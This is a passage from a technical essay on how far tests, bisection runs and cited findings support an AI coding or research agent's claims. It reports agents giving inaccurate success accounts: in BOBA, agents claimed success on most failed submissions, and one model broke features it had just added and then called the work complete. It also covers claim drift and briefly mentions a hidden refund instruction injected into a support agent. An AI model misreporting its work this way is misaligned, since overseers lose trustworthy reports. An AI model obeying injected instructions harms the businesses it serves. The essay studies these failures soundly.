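| Results | Two files with hashes, giving the outcome of every test in every run |
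| Comparison | A script at a named commit that lists each test that passed before and did not pass after |
| Repetitions | One run of each commit, with no retries |

The suite's definition should also include the project's environment, since a missing package can cause tests to be skipped. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping test names, individual outcomes and diagnostic logs, so that a reader can tell a skipped test or a misread log from a completed pass. It also describes an audit of SWE-bench, a widely used set of repair tasks, in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the outcomes of 64 patches in one part of the benchmark and 79 in another, overlapping part.

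The commit matters because agents often keep editing after their tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to see what would have happened if the agent had stopped after passing its own tests. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the final patch differed from the patch at the stopping point in 40 percent of the stopped runs with the agent program SWE-agent, and in 10 percent with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The later edits repaired some patches and broke others, so a test result from before those edits doesn't show whether the final patch works.

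### A flush that did nothing

A project could fill in every field of this pointer correctly and still ship a program that doesn't do what somebody asked for. The clearest example comes from Gao's study, in which two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, made 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks.

Programs often collect text in a buffer before sending it on, and a "flush" sends it immediately. Calling flush on the object that Django's commands use to print output had no effect, and the models' task was to make it work. Devstral did so, but Qwen instead added a flush to every write, and calling flush directly still had no effect.

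The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying output stream has received a flush at any time. Qwen's writes had already caused two, so the test passed. Gao traced where each flush came from, then tried the patches on an output object that accepts text but has no flush function:

| Version | Official test | Flushes from the explicit call | Object without a flush function |
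|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | 0 | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | 1 | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | 0 | Raises an error |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | 1 | Works |

Both working repairs and the faulty one make the failing test pass, so that result doesn't show which repairs work. Gao told them apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call. The official fix passed even after Gao deleted the explicit flush from the test, apparently because Python flushes the object when disposing of it.

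The last column shows a true regression. An output object that used to work now causes an error, yet Qwen's patch passed all the official checks that Gao selected. This is one patch for one issue, and Gao does not estimate how common such cases are. The case does show that a passing test can depend on a different operation from the one its name suggests.

Some of the faults that a few selected tests miss are much easier to find. In another of Gao's cases, both models changed how the testing tool pytest matches warnings and passed their two visible checks, but the change failed pytest's own wider tests. Wu and colleagues report an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's selected tests. When the auditors ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, 68 patches, or 8 percent, failed. Automatically generated tests found 215 more that behaved differently from the official fix,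 though a difference isn't always a fault. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51.

### What an agent's own tests predict

Agents usually run tests, many of which they wrote themselves, to decide whether they have finished. Two benchmarks from late 2026 compare the agents' results on these tests with their results on hidden tests.

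BOBA contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models this way. On average, 51 percent of chains ended with code that passed all of the hidden tests.

The agents ran some tests before nearly every submission. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. These two figures were bound to be close, since most submissions followed a passing run. But the published shares imply that the remaining submissions failed roughly 9 percent of the time, which is only slightly higher. A final pass therefore adds little information about whether the submitted code is right, although agents may have used the tests to find and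 fix earlier mistakes.

The agents' closing messages were even less informative. For five models, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests and 300 that passed. The agents claimed success in 79.3 percent of the failures and 69.7 percent of the passes. One model, Claude Fable 5, accounts for much of that gap, which could be due to chance once that model is excluded. The safest conclusion is that a claim of success did not help identify good work.

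FeatureArc follows the growth of one feature at a time. It has 73 tasks with 263 stages in four programming languages, and each of its ten agents keeps the same conversation through all the stages of a task. Its hidden tests are much harder to pass:

| Stages | Passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4 percent |
| The agent's last test run passed | 52.7 percent |
| The agent's last test run failed | 45.2 percent |
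| The last run passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5 percent |

Here too, a passing run barely changes the odds, and an earlier mistake matters far more. One reason is that an agent writes its tests from the same understanding of the task as its code. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 stages in which the agent's tests addressed every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the agent had received a written specification that explicitly stated the expected behaviour.

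The benchmarks report different rates of agents breaking old behaviour. In 38.5 percent of BOBA's first failures, the new request worked and only earlier behaviour broke. In FeatureArc, agents broke existing tests in only 3.3 percent of the runs where the finished feature worked. The percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable. BOBA's agents also start each request with no memory of the last one, which may matter too.

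In a case from BOBA, GPT-5.6 added three ways to register a command in cleo, a library for command-line programs. The next request was to let developers combine them. The agent saw that the code was only one commit old, decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote it so that two of the three no longer worked alone. All 41 tests of that part of the library passed, because the tests for the previous request were hidden. The agent then wrote, "Implementation and validation are complete." On the narrow reading, it could have said that no visible tests regressed, even though it had broken features it had just added.

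### Weak tests and missing tests

A test can run code without checking what the code does. Code coverage doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only the share of the code that tests execute, but mutation testing reveals it by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the tests fail.

SWE Atlas uses this method in 90 tasks in which agents write tests. The agent's tests must pass on the working program and fail after the evaluators replace the relevant code with a version that does nothing. In one task, the code was a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that the program had already handled, so the correct behaviour was to leave them alone. Its tests checked that the function returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox. These checks still passed when the evaluators replaced the function's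 contents with "return 0". The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the function marked, moved or deleted them.

Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found such weak checks in the work of the best models. GPT-5.4 scored highest on these tasks, at 44 percent, but the score also depends on covering a list of required cases, so it doesn't measure how often the model's tests caught broken code. Newer models may well do better, but if an agent writes both a change and its tests, the project's maintainers should deliberately break the code at least once to see whether any test fails.

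Some behaviour has no test. Much of a coding agent's code belongs to its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, while keeping the model fixed. Each release attempted the same 50 repair tasks twice.

Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) rose by 52 percent per task, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26 percent. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use rose by 131 percent, but the share of tasks solved also rose, from 26 to 33 percent, so some users might have accepted the cost. The changes that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined in both releases had passed all of the project's automated checks, none of which flagged the increase in token use. The developers could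 have truthfully written "no tests regressed" about the first release, even though it raised users' bills by about half.

### What a pass supports

A passing test supports a specific claim: on this commit and in this environment, the program did what the test checks. It also lowers the chance that the change broke something, by an amount that depends on how many faults the suite catches. Suppose one change in ten breaks something, and the suite catches 80 percent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean run, the chance that the change broke something falls from 10 percent to

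(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2 percent.

If the suite catches only 20 percent of faults, the chance is still 8.2 percent. A project can estimate its own catch rate by planting faults, with the same caveats as the sabotage search described earlier. The invented suite would not catch faults that appear only on resuming from a checkpoint, so its clean run is not evidence about the loss spike.

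Software projects can record test results in a standard format defined by in-toto, an open framework for documenting how software was made. The record is a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the tested artifact by its hash. Version 0.1 of the format also requires an overall result (passed, warned or failed) and the configuration of the test run. The statement can also include a link to the run and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. Readers can use the signature to check who issued the statement and whether anyone has altered it since.

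One attestation covers a single state of the software, so the invented claim that no tests regressed needs two, plus the script that compares them. The lists of individual tests are optional, but the comparison is impossible without them. The format has no list for skipped tests. A test that appears in none of the lists may have been skipped, deleted or renamed, or the runner may have crashed before reaching it. A reader will notice the gap only by checking the lists against the suite's definition.

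## Causal claims: tracing a bug to one change

A list of test results can show that a program fails, but not why. The invented agent gives a reason: "The bug stems from the optimizer change." This means that, other things being equal, the loss would not have spiked when training resumed if that one commit of the 64 had been left out.

The records the agent already has can't establish this. The diff of the optimizer change shows which lines are different, but it would look the same if those lines were harmless. An error trace lists the functions that were running when a program failed, but the mistake may be in a function that finished long before. The dates fit the other 63 commits too. The claim needs a pointer to a comparison between runs with the change and runs without it. Usually nobody has done the runs without it, so the agent has to do an experiment before it can write the sentence.

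### Reverting, bisection and delta debugging

If somebody already suspects the optimizer change, the quickest experiment is to revert that commit in the latest version and keep the other 63. The claim passes if the spike disappears. But later commits may depend on the new optimizer, so the program may crash before it resumes training, when no spike could have appeared. The agent should count such a run as unresolved, not clean. Each version should also save and reload its own checkpoint, because an old version may fail on a new file for reasons unrelated to the bug.

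Without a suspect, developers can use bisection, which Git, the most common program for managing commits, automates with a command called bisect. Number the versions from 0, the last one known to be clean, to 64, the latest. Each test of the middle version halves the list of suspects, so 64 commits take six tests. Suppose the optimizer change is commit 41:

| Version tested | Result | Commits still under suspicion |
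|---|---|---|
| 32 | Clean | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | Spike | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | Clean | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | Spike | 41 to 44 |
| 42 | Spike | 41 and 42 |
| 41 | Spike | 41 |

The evidence for the claim is the contrast between versions 40 and 41, which differ only by the optimizer change. Bisection assumes that the bug stays once it appears and that its cause is among the 64 commits. A new graphics driver could also make the loss spike, so the agent should first run version 0 again. If the loss now spikes there, there is no point in bisecting the commits.

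*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging, which also works when the changes have no order or cause a failure only in combination. Given a working version and a set of changes that together break it, the algorithm looks for a minimal subset that still breaks it. It splits the changes into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half fails, the search continues there. If both pass, the failure needs changes from each, so the algorithm searches one half with the other applied, then the reverse. In one of Zeller's examples, changes 3 and 6 out of eight cause a failure only together, and the algorithm finds both in seven tests. When a combination of changes won't build or run, the algorithm tries smaller groups.

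Zeller did this work because DDD, his graphical front end for the debugger GDB, stopped passing arguments to programs after a new GDB release. The two GDB releases differed by 178,000 lines, which Zeller's software divided into 8,721 changes. With random grouping of the changes, the search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Grouping them by directory, file and shared names cut this to 289 tests and 20 hours. Both searches ended at the same line, where a developer had replaced "arguments" with "argument list" in a message. DDD read that message and could not parse the new wording.

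The GDB change caused the failure, but it wasn't obviously a mistake, since the new message was better English. One could equally blame DDD for relying on the exact wording. Experiments like these identify the change that caused the failure, but developers still have to decide which program to fix.

### A bug that appears in 30 percent of runs

So far, one run has been enough to test a version. Suppose instead that the spike appears in only 30 percent of runs with the bug, and never without it. One spike still condemns a version, but one clean run means little, because a faulty version produces one 70 percent of the time. The chance that it produces n clean runs in a row is 0.7ⁿ, and

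0.7¹² = 0.014, while 0.7¹³ = 0.0097.

The agent therefore needs 13 clean runs to clear a version with less than a 1 percent chance of error.

An agent that ran each version only once would almost certainly blame the wrong commit. Four of the six versions in the search above contain the bug, and the chance that all four show it in a single run each is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If a faulty version passes, the search moves on to later commits and ends at one that didn't introduce the bug. With up to 13 runs per version, the search takes about 39 runs on average, 26 for the two clean versions and 13 for the four faulty ones. The chance of clearing any faulty version is then about 4 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent even if all six versions are faulty, the agent needs 18 runs without the bug before it clears a version.

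Someone also has to measure the 30 percent spike rate. If it comes from 12 spikes in 40 runs, the 95 percent interval is about 17 to 47 percent, and if the true rate is 17 percent, clearing a version takes 25 runs without a spike. *Flake bisect*, a tool for Google's V8 JavaScript engine, calibrates the number of repetitions before it starts and stops if it can't reach enough confidence.

A fixed number of runs per version also wastes information. As *bayesian bisection* (2024) points out in an account of one such search, a single unlucky result puts every version already cleared back under suspicion. If version 40 turns out to be faulty after all, version 32 may be faulty too. The alternative is to keep a probability for every commit and update it after every run. If all 64 commits are equally likely at first, the probability that the guilty one is among the first 32 is 50 percent. After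 n clean runs of version 32, it falls to

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1),

which is 41 percent after one run and 1 percent after 13. Google's *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* uses this approach, and can give some commits a higher probability from the start. Its developers evaluated it on more than 13,000 test breakages and report that it locates guilty commits more accurately than traditional bisection.

*Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a similar tool that also handles failures that occur without the bug. In one of its examples, the pass rate of a machine-learning evaluation drops from 95 to 75 percent. A failure is five times as likely after the commit that caused the drop as before it, so a failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that the tested version includes that commit. About one in five of the later failures would probably have happened anyway. The commit can therefore explain the lower pass rate, but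 nobody can say that it caused any particular failure.

### When two changes are involved

Now suppose that the spike is reliable again, and that the 64 commits include a new checkpoint format as well as the new optimizer. The bug might need both changes, or either one might be enough to cause it. Four runs tell these possibilities apart:

| Optimizer | Checkpoint format | If the bug needs both | If either is enough |
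|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Clean | Clean |
| New | Old | Clean | Spike |
| Old | New | Clean | Spike |
| New | New | Spike | Spike |

Reverting the optimizer change compares the last row with the third. If the bug needs both changes, the spike disappears and the optimizer change wrongly looks like the whole cause. If either change is enough, the spike remains and the optimizer change wrongly looks irrelevant. Bisection finds only one commit, the later of the two if the bug needs both and the earlier if either is enough. Delta debugging returns both changes if the bug needs both. If either is enough, it returns one of them, and Zeller advises undoing that one and searching again.

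Lawyers use the term "but-for test" for checking whether something would have happened without the change. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, yet we still want to call Suzy's throw the cause. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, had dealt with such cases by describing the world as variables linked by equations and defining causes by what would happen if some variables changed while others stayed fixed.

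In Halpern's modified version, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an event E if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and E both happened.
2. For some set of other variables W, held at the values they actually had, changing X to some other value would have prevented E.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. The third condition prevents an agent from blaming all 64 commits at once, because removing fewer of them would also remove the spike.

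Let O be 1 if the code contains the new optimizer, F be 1 if it contains the new format, and S be 1 if the loss spikes. If the bug needs both changes, then S = min(O, F). Setting O or F to 0 makes S = 0, so every version of the definition counts each change as a cause. If either change is enough, then S = max(O, F), and the versions disagree. Under the earlier versions, each change is a cause because we can suppose that the other was absent, in which case this one decides whether the loss spikes. The modified version rules this out because the other change was in fact present, so only the pair is a cause, and each change is part of it.

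The modified verdict suits a bug report better because it matches what the developer has to fix. If the bug needs both changes, the developer can remove it by fixing either one, but if either change alone is enough to cause the bug, the developer has to fix both.

The verdict still depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the optimizer change makes the loss spike immediately and training stops there, while the format change would have caused a spike 100 steps later. The optimizer change is then like Suzy's throw, but a model with only the variables O, F and S can't represent this. Halpern and Pearl therefore claim only that one thing causes another in a particular model and context. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) even calls such judgments subjective. The results of the four runs in the table, however, don't depend on which definition a reader prefers.

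A fair summary should therefore report what the runs showed. If the bug occurs only with both changes, the agent could write: "The loss spikes only with both the new optimizer and the new checkpoint format. Reverting either one removes the spike." The original sentence would pass the but-for test, but a team relying on it might give up a faster optimizer when reverting the format would also have removed the spike. If either change alone causes the bug, the agent could write: "The new optimizer and the new checkpoint format each make the loss spike, so both need fixing." A team with only the original sentence would revert the optimizer and still see the spike.

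### How well language models name the guilty commit

Running old versions of a program can be slow or impossible, so researchers have long tried reading the code to find which commits introduced bugs. The standard method, SZZ, dates from 2005 and is named after the initials of its three inventors, including Zeller. It starts from the commit that fixed a bug and attributes the bug to whichever commits last changed the lines that the fix deleted. This doesn't work when the fix only adds lines, or when the bug came from a different file.

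Recent systems use language models instead. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model, GPT-5-mini, five tools for searching a project's history. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) presents Simple-SZZ-Agent, in which an agent picks short strings from the fix and searches for them in the history of every file the fix changed. In *LLMBisect* (2025), OpenAI's o1 compares candidate commits side by side. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. Most of these studies report F1, the combination of precision and recall that AbsenceBench also uses.

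| Study | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2,095 fixes | F1 of 0.75 on Linux and 0.56 to 0.82 on other projects |
| Risse and Böhme | 618 fixes | F1 of 0.81 on Linux and 0.65 to 0.75 on other projects |
| *LLMBisect* | 200 Linux vulnerabilities | 91 percent correct |
| Cao and colleagues | 269 vulnerabilities | F1 of 0.74 on C code, and 0.59 and 0.38 on two sets of Java code, with the best model for each |

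The studies use different samples and don't all average F1 in the same way, so the table can't rank the systems. Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. *LLMBisect* corrected 11 of the 200 commits that Linux developers had named as the causes of bugs.

Models tend to identify any commit that looks relevant as the cause of a bug. When o1 judged candidates one at a time, it accepted more than 1,600 wrong ones for the 200 vulnerabilities. A simple version of the system searched back through the history, stopped at the first commit the model accepted, and was right only 30.5 percent of the time. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of their system's errors. In 24, the system had chosen a plausible commit near the right one, and in another 11 it had stopped at a later, related commit. It had labelled 40 of the 50 wrong answers "high confidence", so a reader could not have used the label to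 spot most of these errors.

Other errors occur because the commit that introduced the bug never reaches the model. This explains 10 of the 18 errors in *LLMBisect* and 4 of the 13 that Risse and Böhme found in a test on 100 recent Linux fixes. In most of these cases, the bug came from a file that the fix didn't touch.

None of these systems runs the program to test its answer. Lyu and colleagues left out Git's bisect command because it requires compiling and running the code. Their prompt includes the but-for question, but the model answers it by reading. An earlier version of Risse and Böhme's system ran a binary search over old versions, as bisection does, but the model judged whether the bug was in each version by reading it, without the test runs that make bisection convincing. Skipping this search changed F1 from 0.81 to 0.82 and halved the cost.

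Reading is sometimes better, because a test that triggers a bug in one version may not work in another. On 32 Linux bugs, *LLMBisect* was right 29 times, and SymBisect, a tool that simulates how the code would run, 24 times. But all of these language-model systems start from a known fix, and the invented bug doesn't have one yet. When Risse and Böhme withheld the text and code of the fix from the earlier version of their system, its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.48. They leave open whether a crash report or a failing test could replace the fix.

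The studies also differ on which commit to blame for a bug. In one Linux bug, an old commit set a pointer to null when an error occurred, and a later commit added a line that used the pointer afterwards. The crash needed both commits. *LLMBisect* blames the later one because it made the bug possible to trigger. Lyu and colleagues exclude commits that merely expose an existing fault, so their rule could point to the older one. They suggest that running the code might help separate the two kinds of commit. For this bug, runs would show only that the crash needs both commits, and someone would still have to judge which was wrong.

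A model's choice is still a good place to start. If the choice is commit 41, the agent can test versions 40 and 41 instead of six versions. For the intermittent bug, that takes about 16 runs instead of 39. The two tests either provide the missing evidence for the model's choice or narrow the search.

### Replaying an agent's run

The same problem arises when a developer asks which of an agent's steps caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The money moved in the third step, but the agent had already decided to send it in the second.

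Causal Agent Replay returns to a chosen step, has the same model choose again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how much the share of bad outcomes changes. Rerunning from an early step also redoes every later choice, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. That step is the last one where a new choice could still have prevented the bad outcome.

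Joint causes need a different calculation. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the model chooses again. With one step held at its bad choice, redrawing the other lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent. The two separate effects add up to 140 percentage points, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 91 points, from 100 to 9 percent. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages a step's effect over the two orders in which the steps can be redrawn:

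½ × [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455.

The two shares then add up to 0.91. When Shah tested such a case, the method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step.

Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. Shah contrasts it with asking a language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step. That approach was right only about 14 percent of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, according to the benchmark's own paper. Shah does not report running Causal Agent Replay on the same cases. The method also needs harmless copies of the agent's tools, because otherwise every repetition would issue another refund.

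### A pointer for the optimizer claim

Once somebody has made the runs, an ordinary derivation record can hold them, with the logs as inputs and the comparison as the operation. If the optimizer change alone causes the invented bug, and the spike is intermittent, the pointer might contain these entries:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Versions 40 and 41, which differ only by the optimizer change, and the latest version with and without that change |
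| Held fixed | The training configuration, data, machines, software libraries and definition of a spike. Each version saved and reloaded its own checkpoint |
| Repetitions | 25 runs of each version, with 0 spikes in version 40, 8 in version 41, 7 in the latest version, and 0 in the latest version without the change |
| Rival causes tested | Without the new checkpoint format, the latest version still spiked in 8 of 25 runs. Version 0, run again on the current machines, spiked in none of 25 |

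If the optimizer change made no difference, all eight spikes in versions 40 and 41 would occur in the same version only about once in 250 times. The result for the checkpoint format shows that the bug doesn't need both changes. The list of rival causes can never be complete, because "nothing else contributed" covers an unlimited number of possible causes, but readers can see which ones the agent tested.

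An agent that has made none of these comparisons can still write something useful: "The spike appeared somewhere in the last 64 commits. We suspect the optimizer change but have not tested it." Its existing logs support the first sentence, and readers can see from the second that the cause is a guess.

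## Conclusions drawn from several findings together

The invented agent can test its causal claim by running the program without the optimizer change. A synthesis claim, a conclusion that rests on several findings taken together, often has no such decisive experiment. Suppose the agent ends its report with one: "The new optimizer is the better choice for long training runs." It offers three findings in support:

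- The 60-hour configuration finished 8 hours sooner with the new optimizer.
- The four 10-hour configurations took as long as before.
- No tests regressed.

Each finding can have a valid pointer to logs or test results. A list of findings is true if every item on it is true, so a reader who has followed all three pointers has checked the list. The conclusion goes further. Write C for the cited records, p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the findings and q for the conclusion, and read ⊨ as "establishes". Then

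C ⊨ p₁, p₂, p₃, but p₁, p₂, p₃ ⊭ q.

No single log contains the 8 percent figure either, but a reader can recompute it from the logs, whereas the reader can't calculate from them which optimizer is better for long runs.

The conclusion is also doubtful. The agent tried only one long configuration, and long runs are the most likely to stop partway and resume from a checkpoint, which is when the loss spikes. The agent attributes that spike to the optimizer in the sentence just before its conclusion.

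### What splitting a conclusion loses

Evaluators often split a report into small claims and check each one against its source, as Onweller and colleagues do. Suppose the agent writes: "The new optimizer saved 8 hours on the 60-hour configuration and broke no tests, so it is the better choice for long runs." Splitting this sentence gives three claims:

| Small claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The new optimizer saved 8 hours on the 60-hour configuration | Supported by two logs |
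| The new optimizer broke no tests | Supported by the test results |
| The new optimizer is the better choice for long runs | No source states this |

A judge that requires a source for every claim will give the sentence two out of three, and would give the same score to one with a sound conclusion. A judge that follows the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which exempts summaries of claims already cited, may skip the last row and award full marks. Neither score depends on whether the conclusion follows from the findings. The table leaves out the word "so", which marks the weakest part of the sentence.

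Attaching all the citations to the conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion follows from them. Every link would lead to a true finding, so the conclusion would look unusually well supported even if it doesn't follow. Splitting the argument into separate claims is still useful for catching false premises, but somebody also has to check the step from the premises to the conclusion.

### Warrants

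In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the rule behind such a step a warrant. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Harry's birth certificate supports the premise but not the warrant, and more evidence of his birthplace wouldn't support the warrant either. The warrant rests on the nationality law of the time, which Toulmin called its backing. The warrant also has exceptions, such as children whose parents were both foreigners.

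The invented conclusion needs a warrant like this: "An optimizer that saves time in one 60-hour configuration and breaks no tests is the better choice for long runs." Once the agent has written that down, a reader can easily see what is wrong with it. With w for the warrant, the full argument is

p₁, p₂, p₃, w ⊨ q.

Most warrants, including Toulmin's, hold only in general, so the conclusion should usually include a "probably".

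### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name for scientific research. A user gives it a data set and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers in an average run. It then writes three or four reports, citing either a paper or a notebook of analysis code for every statement, including its conclusions.

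Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without access to the code or papers behind the statements.

| Type of statement | What the scientists did | Accurate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the data themselves | 47 of 55 (85.5 percent) | 74 to 92 percent |
| Literature | Searched the literature themselves | 23 of 28 (82.1 percent) | 64 to 92 percent |
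| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 (57.9 percent) | 36 to 77 percent |

The published results give only percentages, but no other counts fit them. There were only 19 synthesis statements, so their accuracy is very uncertain, though they were probably less accurate than the rest. If the 21 errors had been distributed at random among all 102 statements, eight or more would have been in these 19 only about 1.6 percent of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from just three reports.

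These figures measure accuracy, not attribution, because the scientists did not check whether each cited notebook or paper supported its statement. One scientist, for example, rejected a strong correlation because Kosmos seemed to have mixed up the values for some of the mice. If the notebook contains the same mix-up, it still supports the statement, even though the statement is false.

For synthesis statements, the scientists received a summary of the relevant findings and had to assume that it was correct. The 57.9 percent therefore measures almost only whether the conclusions followed from the findings. Eight of the 19 conclusions were not reasonable inferences even under that assumption, and others may have rested on false findings.

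Two of the judged statements show the difference a warrant makes. Both come from a study in which researchers activated neurons that lower body temperature in mice. They let one group cool down and kept another warm, and a control group had no activation. Two compounds, betaine and carnosine, rose together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos concluded that this rise depended on temperature, not on the neurons' activity alone. The experiment's design supplied the warrant, and the scientist agreed with the conclusion because the cooled and warm groups had the same activation but different temperatures.

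Kosmos also found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0 percent in the warm ones. It concluded that the difference was an adaptation to cold and could help preserve the membranes. The scientist rejected this conclusion because such a small change might not preserve them. The control mice, at 30.6 percent, also fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The conclusion depended on how large a change would matter, and Kosmos had no basis for judging that.

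### Levels and flows

Kosmos's main finding from the same mice was that cooling changed how the brain handles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of nucleotide precursors fell and levels of finished nucleotides rose, which suggests that the cells were recycling old material. This finding closely matched an analysis by human researchers that was unpublished at the time.

Kosmos then tried to rule out another explanation, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the amounts of finished nucleotides and the amounts of raw material for new synthesis, so it dismissed the explanation. But the researchers had measured each brain only once, and a single measurement of these chemicals doesn't show how fast a pathway is working, just as the water level in a bath can be the same with the tap and drain both closed or both open.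 Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion "cannot be considered definitive" without measurements over time.

A reader who opened the notebook might find every correlation correct, but rerunning the code could not establish the missing premise that new synthesis would have produced a correlation.

The public announcement of Kosmos blurs these distinctions. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), of the company behind the system, write that 79.4 percent of its "conclusions" are accurate, but that figure covers all 102 statements. They also promise that readers can trace every conclusion to the code or passages that "inspired it", but a passage can inspire a conclusion without supporting it.

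### Testing conclusions against random genes

One way to test a warrant is to check whether the same reasoning would support almost any conclusion. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this in *When AI Does Science* for three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation, one of which covered two genes. They replaced the genes Kosmos had picked with random ones and counted how often the random genes did at least as well.

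| Kosmos's proposal | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond through p53, a protective protein | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6 percent |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses certain genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1 percent |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates certain genes | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39 percent |
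| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Ranked patients modestly better than chance | 1.7 percent |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the p53 proposal false and the CDO1 proposal well supported. They judged the 12-gene proposal uncertain because 37 percent of random sets matched it on another measure, the size of the difference in risk. They suggest that Kosmos probably built a convincing story around the p53 result from known biology.

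Both firmer verdicts are a little too strong. With four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would not reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test, so the p53 data could hardly have supported the hypothesis and don't show that it is false. CDO1 needs to be tested on new data, because 39 of 10,000 random genes performed as well as it did. If Kosmos found the gene by searching the same data, it could have found dozens of equally good candidates.

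Other evidence also suggests that synthesis is hard for agents. SciConBench, a benchmark hosted at Princeton University, tests agents on more than 9,000 scientific questions by comparing their answers with conclusions written by experts. The best agent in its first study had a factual F1 score of only 0.337, although newer models may do better.

### Claim drift

A conclusion can also lose its support when a project changes. An agent may plan to add a component to a model, replace the model instead, and then report the result as if the addition had worked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call this claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim a system presents as supported and the evidence for it. A change of plan isn't drift if the system updates its claims to match.

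They built a research system, XCIENTIST, that keeps the links between sources, designs, code and results as a project develops. They then compared its records with those of three other systems on three tasks: memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. For each type of link, the audit rate is

(D + U) / N,

where N is the number of claims that need the link, D the number with a confirmed mismatch, and U the number that the auditors could not verify from the records.

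| Link | Example of drift | XCIENTIST's rates | Other systems' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | A finding from narrow conditions justifies a broad design | 8.3 to 16.7 percent | 37.5 to 88.9 percent |
| Idea to implementation | The code that ran was not the method described | 4.1 to 8.6 percent | 37.5 to 100 percent |
| Experiment to claim | One component gets the credit for the whole system's gain | 3.6 to 7.5 percent | 10 to 50 percent |

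XCIENTIST did better in every comparison, but most of the gap in the total counts across all tasks and links comes from U. A claim that needs several links can appear more than once in these totals.

| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
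| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

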